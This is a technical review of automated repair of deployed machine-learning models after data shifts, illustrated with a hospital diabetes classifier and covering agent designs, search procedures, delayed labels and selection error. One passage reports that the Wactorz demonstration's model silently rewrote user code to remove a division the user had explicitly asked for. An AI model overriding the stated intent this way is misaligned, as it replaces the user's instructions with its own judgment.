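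Here too the set-up limited what the fixed responses could do. Because labels were delayed, they had hardly any new cases to learn from, and retraining on a sliding window scored exactly the same as doing nothing on all five datasets. H-LLM scored the same whether the experiment held the number of corrupt columns or the multiplier constant, as one would expect if it restored the original values. Correcting inputs instead of retraining succeeded in this test, but the fault was one that a single division can undo.

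A further test on the weather data used ten types of model. The paper's text puts H-LLM's improvements at 11 to 31 percentage points, but its results show gains of 4 to 30 points over an unrepaired model. The smallest gains were for models built from decision trees: 4 points for XGBoost, 7 for a single tree and 9 for a random forest. The gain over a random forest retrained on a sliding window was only 2 points, well within the variation between runs. A tree compares each value with a threshold, so an enormous value does no more harm than a merely high one, while in a linear model the error grows with the value. Boosted trees are often used on tables of patient data, so a hospital might well see gains near the bottom of this range.

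The whole repair takes 20 to 40 seconds after an alarm. In a hospital that waits weeks for its labels, this hardly matters.

### Letting the agent write the code

A coding agent can read and write files, run commands and read their output. To repair the HbA1c fault, it could plot the readings by date, notice that they jump on the afternoon of a software update, look up the conversion formula, apply it to the affected rows and check that the converted values resemble the old ones. Nobody would have had to include column conversion in a predefined list of repairs. If the script crashed, the agent could read the error message and try again.

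*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research agents as falling between the two designs. They could write any program, but only through a few fixed steps, such as "draft", "improve" and "debug", each consisting of a single prompt and reply. A debugging step limited to one reply cannot run a small experiment to find out why the program failed. AIRA2 therefore replaces these steps with agents that alternate between reasoning, running code and reading the output until they have something to submit.

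Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how much this freedom helps. They used tasks from MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of 75 past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. In each task, the agent receives a dataset, builds a model and submits predictions, which the benchmark ranks against the human entries. In one condition, the language model got a written overview of the data and had to reply with a complete program. If the program failed, the model got the error message and tried again. In the other condition, it had a working directory and could explore the data, write code and run it. Both conditions allowed six hours, and the prompts were otherwise nearly the same.

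Access to a coding environment had the largest effect in the study. It greatly improved the results of strong models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 did better with it.

### How agents search for a better version

An agent that has produced several versions of a model has to decide which one to work on next. Suppose the deployed diabetes classifier scores 70% on the selection data. Converting the HbA1c values raises this to 80%, and retraining on recent patients without converting raises it to 78%. The agent has since tried three refinements of the 80% version, which scored 76%, 75% and 74%. The usual search procedures would continue differently:

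- **Chain** always builds on the most recent version, here the third refinement, at 74%.
- **Greedy search** builds on the best version so far, so it would try a fourth refinement of the 80% version.
- **Upper-confidence-bound search** gives a bonus to versions that the agent has rarely built on.
- **Independent attempts**, also called best-of-N, start from scratch each time and keep the best result.
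- **Evolutionary search** keeps a population of versions, picks parents at random with a preference for good ones, and changes one parent or combines two.

The upper-confidence-bound rule in Brilliantov and colleagues' study picks the version n with the highest value of

U(n) = rank(n)/(V − 1) + c √(ln(V + 1)/(k(n) + 1)).

V is the number of versions so far, and k(n) is how many times the agent has built directly on version n. The term rank(n) is the number of versions that scored lower than the best score reached by n or any of its descendants. The constant c, set to 0.75, determines how strongly the rule favours neglected versions.

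In the example, V is 6. The 80% version has the top rank, 5, but the agent has already built on it three times, so its value is 1 + 0.52 = 1.52. The 78% version has rank 4 and no descendants, so its value is 0.80 + 1.05 = 1.85. This is the highest value of the six, so the agent would go back to the 78% version. With ranks instead of raw scores, the same c works whether a task measures accuracy in per cent or error in dollars.

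AIRA2's evolutionary search also uses ranks. If a population has N versions and version i has rank rᵢ, where 1 is the best, the probability of choosing it as a parent is

p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T).

With four versions and T = 1, the selection probabilities from best to worst are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, so the search concentrates on the best versions. Combining parents is useful when their repairs address different faults. For example, one version might convert the HbA1c values and another might add a medication column, and their offspring could do both. AIRA2 runs eight such agents at once, each on its own GPU, and gives each agent a new parent as soon as it finishes.

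### How much the search procedure matters

Brilliantov and colleagues compared four of these procedures (all but the evolutionary one) on 29 tasks, with the same model, GLM 5.2, and 24 hours on one GPU for each. They also tested Malena, in which a single agent worked in one continuous session with no outer procedure and decided for itself what to try. The scores below are the average percentage of human competitors that the agent beat.

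| Procedure | Average percentile |
|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.9 |
| Greedy | 66.2 |
| Chain | 64.7 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 |

No difference among the four search procedures was statistically significant. The largest, 2.7 points between the upper-confidence-bound rule and independent attempts, had a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. The continuous session won medals significantly more often than any of the four, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. Its lead in percentile was clear only over the chain and the independent attempts.

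The agents' logs show possible reasons why the simplest arrangement, a continuous session, did so well. The agent built one general pipeline and kept adjusting it, reusing its partly trained models and its code for loading and splitting the data. It tried a broad range of techniques early on and turned to combining models near the end, shifting from exploring to refining without a search procedure to impose the change.

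Using more agents did not help either. On 14 tasks of medium difficulty, the single session won a medal 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when the session was encouraged to delegate to helper agents, 52.4% when three sessions ran in parallel, and 33.3% when those three sessions could also message each other.

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared the plain session with four more elaborate published systems under equal conditions. With GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best of the four in 47.1%. With Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in this comparison, one of the elaborate systems had a better average than the plain session, though not by a clear margin. Fixed procedures may still help a model that can't plan a long session by itself. Model usage for the plain session cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for one of the other systems, because the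 plain session resends its whole growing history at every turn. Renting the GPU for a day cost more than either, at $24 to $85.

AIRA2's evolutionary search reached an average percentile of 81.5 on a very similar set of tasks after 24 hours. But it used eight GPUs instead of one and a different language model, so we can't tell from these results which procedure is better.

For the hospital, these findings favour a single capable agent with the data, a place to run code and enough time, rather than a group of agents. But the findings come from building models, not repairing them. A Kaggle competitor has a stated goal and can mostly trust the labels, whereas a repair agent may have a wrong diagnosis, corrupt labels and a fault that lies in another department's software. None of the 29 tasks tests whether an agent would notice these problems.

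### Newer repair systems

*KC-Agent* (Bravo-Rocca, Guitart and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for repairing models whose data have drifted. The agent combines a menu of its own past successful fixes with free code-writing. When new data arrive, it computes a set of summary statistics, looks for similar cases in its memory and reuses the fix that worked there. If this raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, it stops. Otherwise it starts a slower search, making one small change at a time, such as adjusting a single setting or adding one preprocessing step. It keeps each change that improves the score, undoes the others and saves the successful ones to its memory.

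Bravo-Rocca and colleagues tested it on five datasets, starting each time from a random forest trained on the old data. The results were:

| System | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| KC-Agent | 76.8% | 13 seconds |
| Slow search only | 76.2% | 141 seconds |
| Fast reuse only | 75.4% | 14 seconds |
| CodeAct, a general coding agent | 74.4% | 113 seconds |
| A single call to the language model | 63.0% | 17 seconds |

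The memory's main benefit is speed. KC-Agent was about as accurate as its slow search and took a tenth of the time, because it settled 68% of cases by reuse alone. On the financial data, the share settled this way rose from 45% in the first round to 73% in the third. KC-Agent was 2.4 points more accurate than CodeAct, which is a small difference compared with the variation between datasets (a standard deviation of about 11 points for both systems).

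KC-Agent also ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Brilliantov and colleagues' results with Gemma 4 suggest that weak models are the ones that benefit from extra structure, so the advantage might shrink or disappear with a current model. The memory would probably still save time in a hospital where the same faults recur. But it could mislead the agent if two faults have similar statistics and need different fixes, as with the miscalibrated analyser and the new diagnostic threshold.

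The paper proves that KC-Agent never lowers a model's score, since the agent keeps only changes that raise it. But the proof applies only to the data on which the agent measures the score, and a change can do better there by luck and worse on new patients. Bravo-Rocca and colleagues do not describe a separate final test set that would reveal this. Three of the five datasets are synthetic and originally came from GPT-4, and the two that the paper calls real-world come from a NASA simulator of jet engines.

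*Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane, 2026) proposes using a language model to coordinate specialised agents for cleaning, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. In a drift experiment on a simulated stream of sensor faults, the system detected the drift at once and recovered within one monitoring window by retraining and adjusting its decision threshold. Its F1-score rose from 0.495 after the drift to 0.667 after the repair.

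Two simpler arrangements finished with higher scores. A single agent reached 0.676, although it took two windows. A manually designed pipeline scored 0.681 both before and after its recovery step, so the drift seems to have done it little harm. These differences are tiny and come from one random seed, so the ranking could easily change. It is also unclear whether the experiment tested language models at all. On a related task, the multi-agent system finished in 0.26 seconds, which is very fast for even one call to a large model, let alone several agents conversing. The run may have used ordinary scripts in place of the agents.

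The automated system did slightly worse in the one comparison with manual work. The H-LLM and KC-Agent experiments did not include a comparison with an engineer who had the same data and an afternoon to work on it. An engineer would probably also have noticed an age of 188.

### When the deployed model is a language model

Some deployed models are themselves language models. The hospital might use one to read discharge letters and record whether each patient has diabetes. If it starts making mistakes, a repair agent has several things it could change:

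- **The prompt.** The agent could add a sentence explaining that HbA1c may appear in either unit. This takes seconds, and restoring the old text reverses it.
- **An adapter.** This is a small set of extra weights that the hospital trains while the original model stays fixed. Removing the adapter brings back the original behaviour.
- **The training examples.** The agent could correct mislabelled letters or add new ones and then train again. Corrupt examples do the same harm here as in the classifier.
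- **The surrounding code.** A program has to fetch the letters, send them to the model and extract the answer, and any of these steps can fail.

If the hospital rents the model from another company, it may be unable to change the weights. The agent can then only change the prompt or the code, or switch to another model.

The fault in a language-model agent is often outside the prompt. In *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) collected 930 bugs in such agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums and sorted the fixes into 23 types. Only 5–7% of the fixes changed the prompt. On Stack Overflow, the most common type was adding a missing step, such as loading or transforming data, and many fixes dealt with changes in the software libraries that developers relied on. The sample consists of problems that developers reported, mostly crashes, so it probably underrepresents applications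 whose answers slowly get worse. Prompt changes may be more common for those applications.

Sometimes the prompt causes a failure that looks like a fault in the code. In one case, an agent could not answer "What's my name?" from the earlier conversation, which looked like a memory fault. It answered correctly when the user asked "Do you know my name?" The memory was working, so a repair agent would not have fixed the problem by rewriting it.

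To test automatic repair, Islam and colleagues collected 37 of these bugs that produce wrong output without an error message. In their system, also called SelfHeal, one agent writes a fix and another criticises it, for up to three rounds. The first agent can look up rules that summarise how developers fixed similar bugs, and both can search the web. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system fixed 22 of the 37 bugs, averaging $0.44 and just over five minutes per bug. With GPT-5.2, it fixed 20, averaging $0.05 and 42 seconds. The Gemini version fixed five fewer bugs without web search and seven fewer without the rules, so knowledge of past fixes helped here, as it did for KC-Agent.

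SelfHeal may succeed less often in real deployments, because in these tests its critic agent receives the test file for the bug it is reviewing. When the hospital's letter-reading program goes wrong, nobody has written a test that describes the right behaviour. SelfHeal also returns its third attempt even if the critic has rejected all three.

An agent can also repair a program while it is running. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes small programs that then run for months, for example to watch a camera and switch on a lamp. When a program keeps failing, the system sends its code and the error message to the language model, installs the corrected code and continues with the stored data intact.

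In the recorded demonstration, a user asks for a program that counts the people in front of a camera and divides the count by zero once it reaches ten. At ten, the program fails three times in four seconds. The language model rewrites it, and the count goes on to eleven and twelve. The new code no longer divides by zero, although the user had explicitly asked for the division. Kasnesis and colleagues write, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." They report only this run, so they give no success rate. The same thing could easily happen in a hospital. If the letter-reading program crashed on every letter with HbA1c in mmol/mol, code that skipped those letters would stop the crashes but leave the patients in them unrecorded.

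## The data on which candidate fixes are tested

A repair loop has to compare its candidate fixes on labelled cases, and after a shift it has few suitable ones. The hospital may hold tens of thousands of old labelled records, but they describe conditions that no longer exist, and the deployed model would usually score best on them. Recent patients' records reflect current conditions better, but there are few of them, the diagnoses needed to label them arrive weeks later, and the fault that degraded the classifier may have damaged them too.

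### The backtesting window

Rauba and colleagues test fixes on a *backtesting window*, which is labelled data from between the onset of a shift and the repair. Let t₀ be the time of the shift and t₁ the time when the loop detects it, with P the distribution before the shift and P′ the one after it. The window is the interval from t₀ to t₁, on the condition that

(xₜ, yₜ) ~ P′ for every t with t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁.

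This uses the data that arrive during the detection delay. In the earlier example, the Drift Detection Method raised the alarm 100 patients after the unit change, and all 100 come from P′. A faster detector would leave fewer patients from P′ to test on.

H-LLM's algorithm departs from this definition because it can't observe t₀. It starts the window at the alarm instead and then waits for a preset period. The window's size no longer depends on the detector, and patients from before the shift are less likely to be included, but the failing classifier stays in service for longer.

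Either version assumes a single sudden change from P to P′, as Rauba and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the hospital moves its laboratories to the new HbA1c unit over five weeks, a fifth each week. In a window from the first week, 20% of records are in mmol/mol. A fix that deletes those records and retrains might be right about 85% of the unaffected patients and 50% of the affected ones, for an overall accuracy of 78%. By the fifth week every record is affected, and the fix's accuracy has fallen to 50%.

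When changes recur, the window leaves out older records that may be useful again. If the patient mix changes every winter, for example, last winter's records may be the best available test for this winter's fix. A fix chosen in February may also be wrong by May, because the patient mix may have changed again.

When change is slow and continuous, no window is fully representative, and choosing its length means trading bias against sampling error. Suppose a fix has a true accuracy of about 80%, which falls by half a point a day, and the hospital gets 200 labelled patients a day. One day's patients give an unbiased estimate of today's accuracy, but with a standard error of 2.8 points. Ten days' patients reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, but their average is 2.25 points too high. With four days, the bias is 0.75 points and the standard error is 1.4, so the overall error is smaller than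 with one day or ten.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for choosing the window length automatically. For each possible window, the method computes the average loss and a margin for noise. It compares that average with those of all shorter windows and treats any gap too large to fit within the margins as evidence of change. It then chooses the window with the smallest sum of gap and margin. If the loss changes by at most Δ per period and each period supplies one case, the best length is of order Δ^(−2/3). The error is then of order Δ^(1/3), so the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

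To compare two fixes, the method works on the difference between their losses. This allows longer windows, because a shift that makes both fixes five points worse leaves the difference unchanged. With more than two fixes it runs a knockout tournament. Han and colleagues tested it on the weekly share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which drifts slowly, and on monthly flat prices in Dubai, which change more abruptly. Lower numbers are better:

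| Selection window | Share of papers (excess error × 1,000) | Flat prices (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window was never the best, and a fixed window of 16 periods matched it exactly on both tasks. But nobody would have known to choose 16 beforehand, and the worst fixed windows did much worse. In these tests, the labels for the current period were already available, which is rarely true in a hospital.

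### What late labels cost

Suppose the hospital sees 200 patients a day, the shift happens at the start of day 1, and each diagnosis arrives 30 days after the visit. The labels of the first n patients after the shift are then complete on day

30 + n/200.

It takes until day 40 to collect labels for 2,000 patients. By then the faulty classifier has assessed 8,000 people, 6,000 of whom still have no label. If the right fix would raise accuracy by ten percentage points, each further day of waiting adds about 20 wrong predictions.

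The wait can be much longer if the loop follows H-LLM's algorithm to the letter. A detector that relies on errors gets its first post-shift label after 30 days and raises the alarm during day 31. If the window includes only patients who arrive after the alarm, their 2,000th label comes on day 71. A test on the inputs could raise the alarm on day 1, but the 2,000th label would still not arrive until about day 40.

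Sadeghian and colleagues call the latest date for which labels exist the *label frontier*. Calculations that depend on accuracy must stop there, but checks on the inputs can run up to the present. They also track label availability, the share of cases in a window whose labels have arrived. On day 40, labels have arrived for 25% of the patients seen since the shift. Their software tests that no accuracy calculation uses data from after the frontier. This precaution is sensible in experiments on historical data, where every label is already on file and a program can easily use one too early.

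The data may shift again while labels are pending. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as a compounding problem, because drift during the wait makes the existing evidence go stale faster. On day 40, the hospital knows how each fix would have done on days 1 to 10.

Late labels only make an estimate of a classifier's performance out of date if the delay is unrelated to the patient's diagnosis and the classifier's decision. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, distinguish this from selective labelling, which biases the estimate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and the classifier flags 120 patients, 70 of them correctly, so it finds 70% of the cases. If doctors order a confirmatory test only for flagged patients, the 30 missed cases are never recorded, and the classifier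 appears to have found every case. Tests on these records would not show the benefit of a candidate fix that catches those 30.

The hospital can correct this by also testing a random tenth of the 880 unflagged patients. It would expect to find three with diabetes and would count each as ten. If it tests no unflagged patients, it cannot use any statistical method to check what happened in that group.

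The timing of labels can also depend on the diagnosis. If a positive result reaches the records within a week, but the hospital assumes a patient is healthy only after 30 days without one, almost all the labelled patients from the last 30 days will have diabetes. The loop should then leave out everyone seen in that period, including those who already have a label.

### Substitutes for fresh labelled cases

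The simplest substitute is the newest labelled batch, however old. Rauba and colleagues suggest it when labels arrive slowly, and it works if nothing important has changed since the batch was collected. At the hospital, the newest labels on day 20 belong to patients seen about ten days before the shift. The incumbent model performs well on those patients, so the loop would probably keep it.

**Importance weighting** makes old labelled data resemble the new population. Each old case i counts in proportion to how much more common its inputs have become:

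w(xᵢ) = P′(xᵢ)/P(xᵢ), estimated loss = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The hospital could compute the weights on day 1, because the new inputs need no labels. Suppose 20% of its old patients were over 60 and now 50% are. Older patients get a weight of 2.5 and younger ones 0.625. One fix has an error rate of 10% on younger patients and 30% on older ones, and a rival has 13% and 20%. On the unweighted old data, the first fix has the lower error rate, 14.0% against 14.4%. With the weights, its error rate is 20.0% and the rival's is 16.5%, so the rival is the better choice for the new population.

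*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) covers importance-weighted cross-validation, which is used because ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift. The method assumes that P′(y | x) = P(y | x), so it can't test a fix for a changed definition of diabetes. Like the reweighting in Zhang and colleagues' diagnostic method, it also can't handle the HbA1c unit change.

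Large weights make the estimate unreliable. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², roughly measures how many equally weighted cases the data are worth. In the example above, 1,000 old records are worth 640. If only 2% of the old patients had been over 60, the 1,000 records would be worth 78, because 20 people would carry half the total weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) reports that weighting often failed with many inputs, even with the true weights, and that reducing the number of inputs helped. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (Kouw, 2017) notes that weighted cross-validation chooses model settings poorly when large weights are likely, and proposes a correction that reduces the variance.

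Leest and colleagues, whose churn experiment showed how badly weighting fails after a data fault, combine weighting with a copy of the fault in the old labelled data. For the HbA1c error, the hospital would convert the readings in its old labelled records to mmol/mol, weight the patients by inputs that the fault did not affect, such as age, and run the classifier with and without the proposed repair. The difference in performance estimates the repair's gain without any current labels. For missing-data faults in the churn model, the estimated gain in F1 was off by 1.55 points on average, compared with 2.36 points without the weights and 3.25 points when repairs were assumed to gain nothing.

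These tests can also show which repair matters. In a simulated twelve-week deployment with five faults, a failed table join affected many records in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1-score. However, the experimenters told the method which faults were present. A repair agent would have to rely on its own diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis would carry over into the test. If it blamed the analyser when a committee had changed the threshold, it would simulate a faulty analyser in its test data, and recalibration would score best.

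**Synthetic cases** raise the same difficulty, because they also need correct labels. In *Verify, Augment, Improve*, Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues (2026) get trustworthy labels from a detailed simulator. They repair a model that predicts whether a hospital robot will complete its mission, using the simulator to label new cases close to those the model got wrong. The repaired models made better decisions, with average gains of 6.89% and 10.88%. No comparable simulator can determine whether an invented patient has diabetes. Rauba and colleagues mention synthetic data as an option but regard it as experimental.

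**Accuracy estimates without labels** usually rely on the classifier's confidence. If it gives a patient a 70% probability of diabetes, Prati and de Faria count the case as 0.7 of a correct flag and 0.3 of a false one, then replace these fractions when the label arrives. They first calibrate the probabilities on labelled cases, because the bias of the estimate depends on the calibration error. On real data, this recovered recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1.

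Accuracy estimated from a model's confidence can be badly wrong after a fault. A logistic regression that receives an HbA1c of 39 instead of 5.7 will probably put nearly everyone's risk of diabetes close to 100%. Its estimated accuracy will then be almost perfect, even though it is wrong about nearly every healthy patient. Comparing fixes by confidence also favours overconfident ones. A fix with 95% average confidence and 75% accuracy would rank above one with 82% confidence and 80% accuracy.

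Some newer methods use more than the model's confidence. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the outcome and a few inputs shift together. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) compares the deployed model's predictions with a reference drawn partly from a separate foundation model, because the deployed model's biases grow after a shift. Neither method can detect a change in the definition of diabetes if the patients' inputs stay the same. Label-free estimates are therefore more useful for deciding which fixes to test first than which to install.

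### How much testing added in H-LLM

To measure what each stage contributes, Rauba and colleagues removed them one at a time on the diabetes task:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full H-LLM | 76% |
| No testing | 62% |
| No diagnosis | 52% |
| No monitoring | 52% |
| No fixes | 52% |
| No repair loop | 52% |

Without testing, H-LLM installed the first fix GPT-4 listed, which gained 10 points over no repair. Testing the fixes gained another 14. Two of the other ablation results follow from the design, since a loop that never receives an alarm or never proposes a fix can't change anything. The ablation has no error bars, but in the paper's wider comparison, where the full and unrepaired versions had the same averages as in the ablation, their standard deviations were 8 and 16 points.

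Testing also protects H-LLM from false alarms, because H-LLM keeps the deployed model when no candidate fix scores higher. In another experiment, H-LLM was more accurate with a more sensitive detector.

Rauba and colleagues also varied the size of the backtesting window and the number of corrupt values, using fixes that delete suspect records. With more corruption, the fixes became less effective and their accuracies more similar. With a larger window, the accuracies differed more, and the paper concludes that a large window helps to select better fixes. That is plausible, but the larger differences are weak evidence for it, because they don't show whether the fix with the highest score is also the best on other patients.

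All of these experiments suited the window well, because the simulator made one sudden change and the diabetes task provided labels immediately. If the labels had come 30 days late, the 14 points from testing would have arrived more than a month after the fault.

### Keeping the data roles apart

By day 40, the hospital has 2,000 labelled patients from after the shift. It could divide them by date of visit:

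| Data | Permitted uses |
|---|---|
| Old labelled records | Diagnosis; fitting, where the old relation still holds |
| New patients without labels | Diagnosis; calculating importance weights |
| Days 1–6 (1,200 patients) | Diagnosis and fitting |
| Days 7–8 (400 patients) | Selection; fitting again once the choice is final |
| Days 9–10 (400 patients) | One final test |

Diagnosis and testing need separate data because a fix can suit particular patients before any training starts. If the agent notices that the classifier did badly on five patients with high cholesterol and proposes a filter for them, a test on the same five will overstate how well the filter works. A coding agent that can read every row has far more opportunities to fit fixes to particular patients than GPT-4 had with its summary statistics, and AIRA2 even hides the selection labels from its agents. Comparing many fixes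 on the same 400 patients adds a separate error, even if the agent never sees those patients.

H-LLM does not separate these roles. After selecting a fix on the backtesting window, it retrains on both that window and the data it inspected after the alarm. The diagnosis and the window also appear to use the same incoming batches. Retraining on the selection data is reasonable because recent labels are valuable, but the deployed classifier then differs from the one selected in the test, and no unused data are left to check it.

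This probably did not inflate the paper's results. In the simulation, the classifier predicts each batch before learning from it, so the later batches work as a final test. But a hospital has to decide before seeing the patients in those later batches.

If the final test is disappointing and the agent tries again, those 400 patients have become selection data, and the hospital needs 400 new ones for the next final test. At 200 labels a day, that takes two more days, which is short compared with the 40 days it has already waited.

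Splitting by date imitates real use, where a model learns from earlier patients and predicts later ones. Leest and colleagues divide their churn, taxi-trip and loan data this way. The split above is still slightly too favourable, because the test patients follow directly after the training patients. In real use, labels arrive 30 days late, so the newest patient record in the training data is always at least a month old.

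If conditions are still changing, a split by date also gives the training, validation and test sets different populations. Han and colleagues instead divide each period's data at random among the three sets, so that each set has cases from every period. This is safe if the cases are unrelated, but hospital visits often aren't. Someone who comes on day 2 and again on day 8 has the same age and nearly the same cholesterol both times. If the two visits fall in different sets, a flexible model can memorise that combination and the diagnosis from one visit, then be scored as having predicted the diagnosis at the other. All of a patient's visits should therefore go in the same set, whether the hospital splits the data by date or at random.

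### When the selection data are corrupt too

In the main H-LLM experiment, the corruption affected all the data after the shift, including the window. The window was therefore a fair test of how a fix would perform in the simulated future, where new records continued to be corrupt. It would be a poor test if someone were about to correct the fault.

One fix for the HbA1c error converts any reading above 20 back to per cent, and another retrains the classifier on the readings in mmol/mol. Both might score 80% on the window, but only the conversion rule will still work once the laboratory restores the old unit. The hospital could tell the two apart by also testing them on clean records from before the fault.

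The loop must also score every fix on the same patients. Suppose the window has 400 clean records and 100 corrupt ones, and a classifier gets 360 of the clean records and 50 of the corrupt ones right. Its accuracy is 82%. If a filter meant for the training data also removes the corrupt records from the window, the accuracy rises to 90% even though no prediction has changed.

Corrupt labels do more damage, because they can rank a worse fix above a better one. Suppose 100 of 500 patients have diabetes, but the coding department has left the diagnosis off 40 of their records. A classifier that is right about all 500 patients scores 92%, while one that misses exactly those 40 scores 100%. A larger window would not help, because its labels would have the same gaps. The hospital needs labels from another source, such as a clinician's review of a random sample of charts.

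## Choosing among fixes: the statistics of selection error

A loop that tests many fixes on the same patients and installs the one with the highest score will usually overestimate how good that fix is. Suppose the repair agent proposes 20 fixes for the diabetes classifier and all of them are useless, so each has a true accuracy of 80%, the same as the incumbent. The loop tests them on 500 labelled patients. Each score has a standard error of

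√(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.0179,

or about 1.8 percentage points, so a fix can easily score 78% or 82% by luck. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning fix will therefore score about 83.3%, which is 3.3 points too high. With 5 useless fixes the average excess would be 2.1 points, with 100 it would be 4.5, and with 1,000 it would be 5.8.

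The estimated excess of 3.3 points assumes that the fixes err independently. Real fixes are mostly variants of one classifier and misclassify many of the same patients, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two fixes' errors is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, it would be about 1.7 points.

*Selection overfitting* means choosing a fix because it fits chance features of the selection data. In this example all 20 fixes are equally good, so it only makes the chosen fix look better than it is. It does more damage if one fix has a true accuracy of 83% and the other 19 are still at 80%. With 500 patients and independent errors, the better fix scores highest only about 44% of the time, because at least one of the other 19 often scores higher by chance. The *selection gap* is the difference in true performance between the best available candidate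 and the one the loop picked. Here it averages about 1.7 percentage points. With 5,000 patients, the better fix would almost always score highest.

Selection error matters little when the fixes' scores are far apart. In H-LLM's main experiment, at 5% corruption, the unrepaired classifier scored 0.44 and the repaired one 0.90, a difference that two points of noise can't reverse. Selection error is a problem for smaller repairs and false alarms.

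### Overfitting in model selection

The classic account is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They split the expected squared error of a selection score into its squared bias and its variance. Bias alone need not affect the choice, because a score that overstates every fix by five points still ranks them correctly. A score that is right on average but varies widely between samples can still rank them wrongly. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias.

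They first demonstrated this on an artificial problem with two inputs, where they could compute the true error. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn to test a model trained on the rest. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for roughly the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. When they instead chose settings using separate validation sets, the choices varied widely with 64 cases and clustered much more closely around the best settings with 256.

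They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version had one scale for all inputs, and the flexible version had one for each. Since the flexible version can imitate the simple one by making all its scales equal, its best possible performance is at least as good. In practice it was significantly better on only one dataset, and the simple version was significantly better on most. On the diabetes benchmark, which has eight inputs and 468 training cases, the flexible version had the better selection score (a squared error of 141 against 146) but the worse test error (24.5% against 23.3%). On heart disease, with 170 training cases, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

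Giving a repair agent more freedom is risky because a larger set of possible fixes includes more that work well only on the data used to choose among them.

### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in ordinary searches over model settings. They call the setting with the best validation score so far the leader, and define *overtuning* as the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point. If successive leaders have true errors of 20%, 17% and 18%, the overtuning is one percentage point, because the search replaced the 17% model with a worse one.

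They also divide this by the largest improvement any leader achieved over the starting point, which gives the relative overtuning. That improvement was three points in the example, so the relative overtuning is one third. A value above 1 means the search ended with something worse than it started with.

A reanalysis of seven large collections of past searches found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of runs and above 1 in about 10%. The collections differed a lot. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

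These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which the search improved true performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by a tiny improvement gives meaningless numbers. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the figures don't cover searches that had almost nothing to find, such as those a repair loop runs in response to a false alarm.

Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 runs more closely to see what made overtuning more likely. In their statistical model, the odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 cases than with 500, and 38% lower with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times than with a single validation set. The odds roughly doubled as a search went on, then levelled off. They were about five times as high for CatBoost, a library for boosted trees, as for a penalised linear model. In some of the other collections, however, boosted trees showed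 little overtuning and neural networks showed the most.

Most remedies had limited effects. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it also keeps the search from finding better settings. Drawing a new random split for every candidate clearly helped when the search used a single validation set and one particular accuracy measure, but across all experimental conditions combined it made overtuning slightly worse. Cross-validation was the most reliable remedy, though it takes more computing time because each candidate must be trained several times.

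For the hospital, cross-validation could also overstate how well the fixes work. The agent examined the patients from days 1 to 6 for its diagnosis, so its fixes may work better on them than on new patients, and resplitting the data would not remove this bias. Testing each fix on all 1,600 patients from days 1 to 8, instead of the 400 from days 7 and 8, would however cut the standard error from 2 points to 1.

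Data-cleaning fixes are subject to the same selection error as model settings. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats preprocessing choices, such as which values to remove, as settings that an analyst tunes, and notes that researchers have no commonly agreed solution to overtuning. It also describes a more extreme form, in which the analyst chooses a setting by its error on the same cases that trained the model. An agent would do this if it tried several filters on the training table and kept the one that gave the lowest training error.

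### A guarantee for fixes chosen in advance

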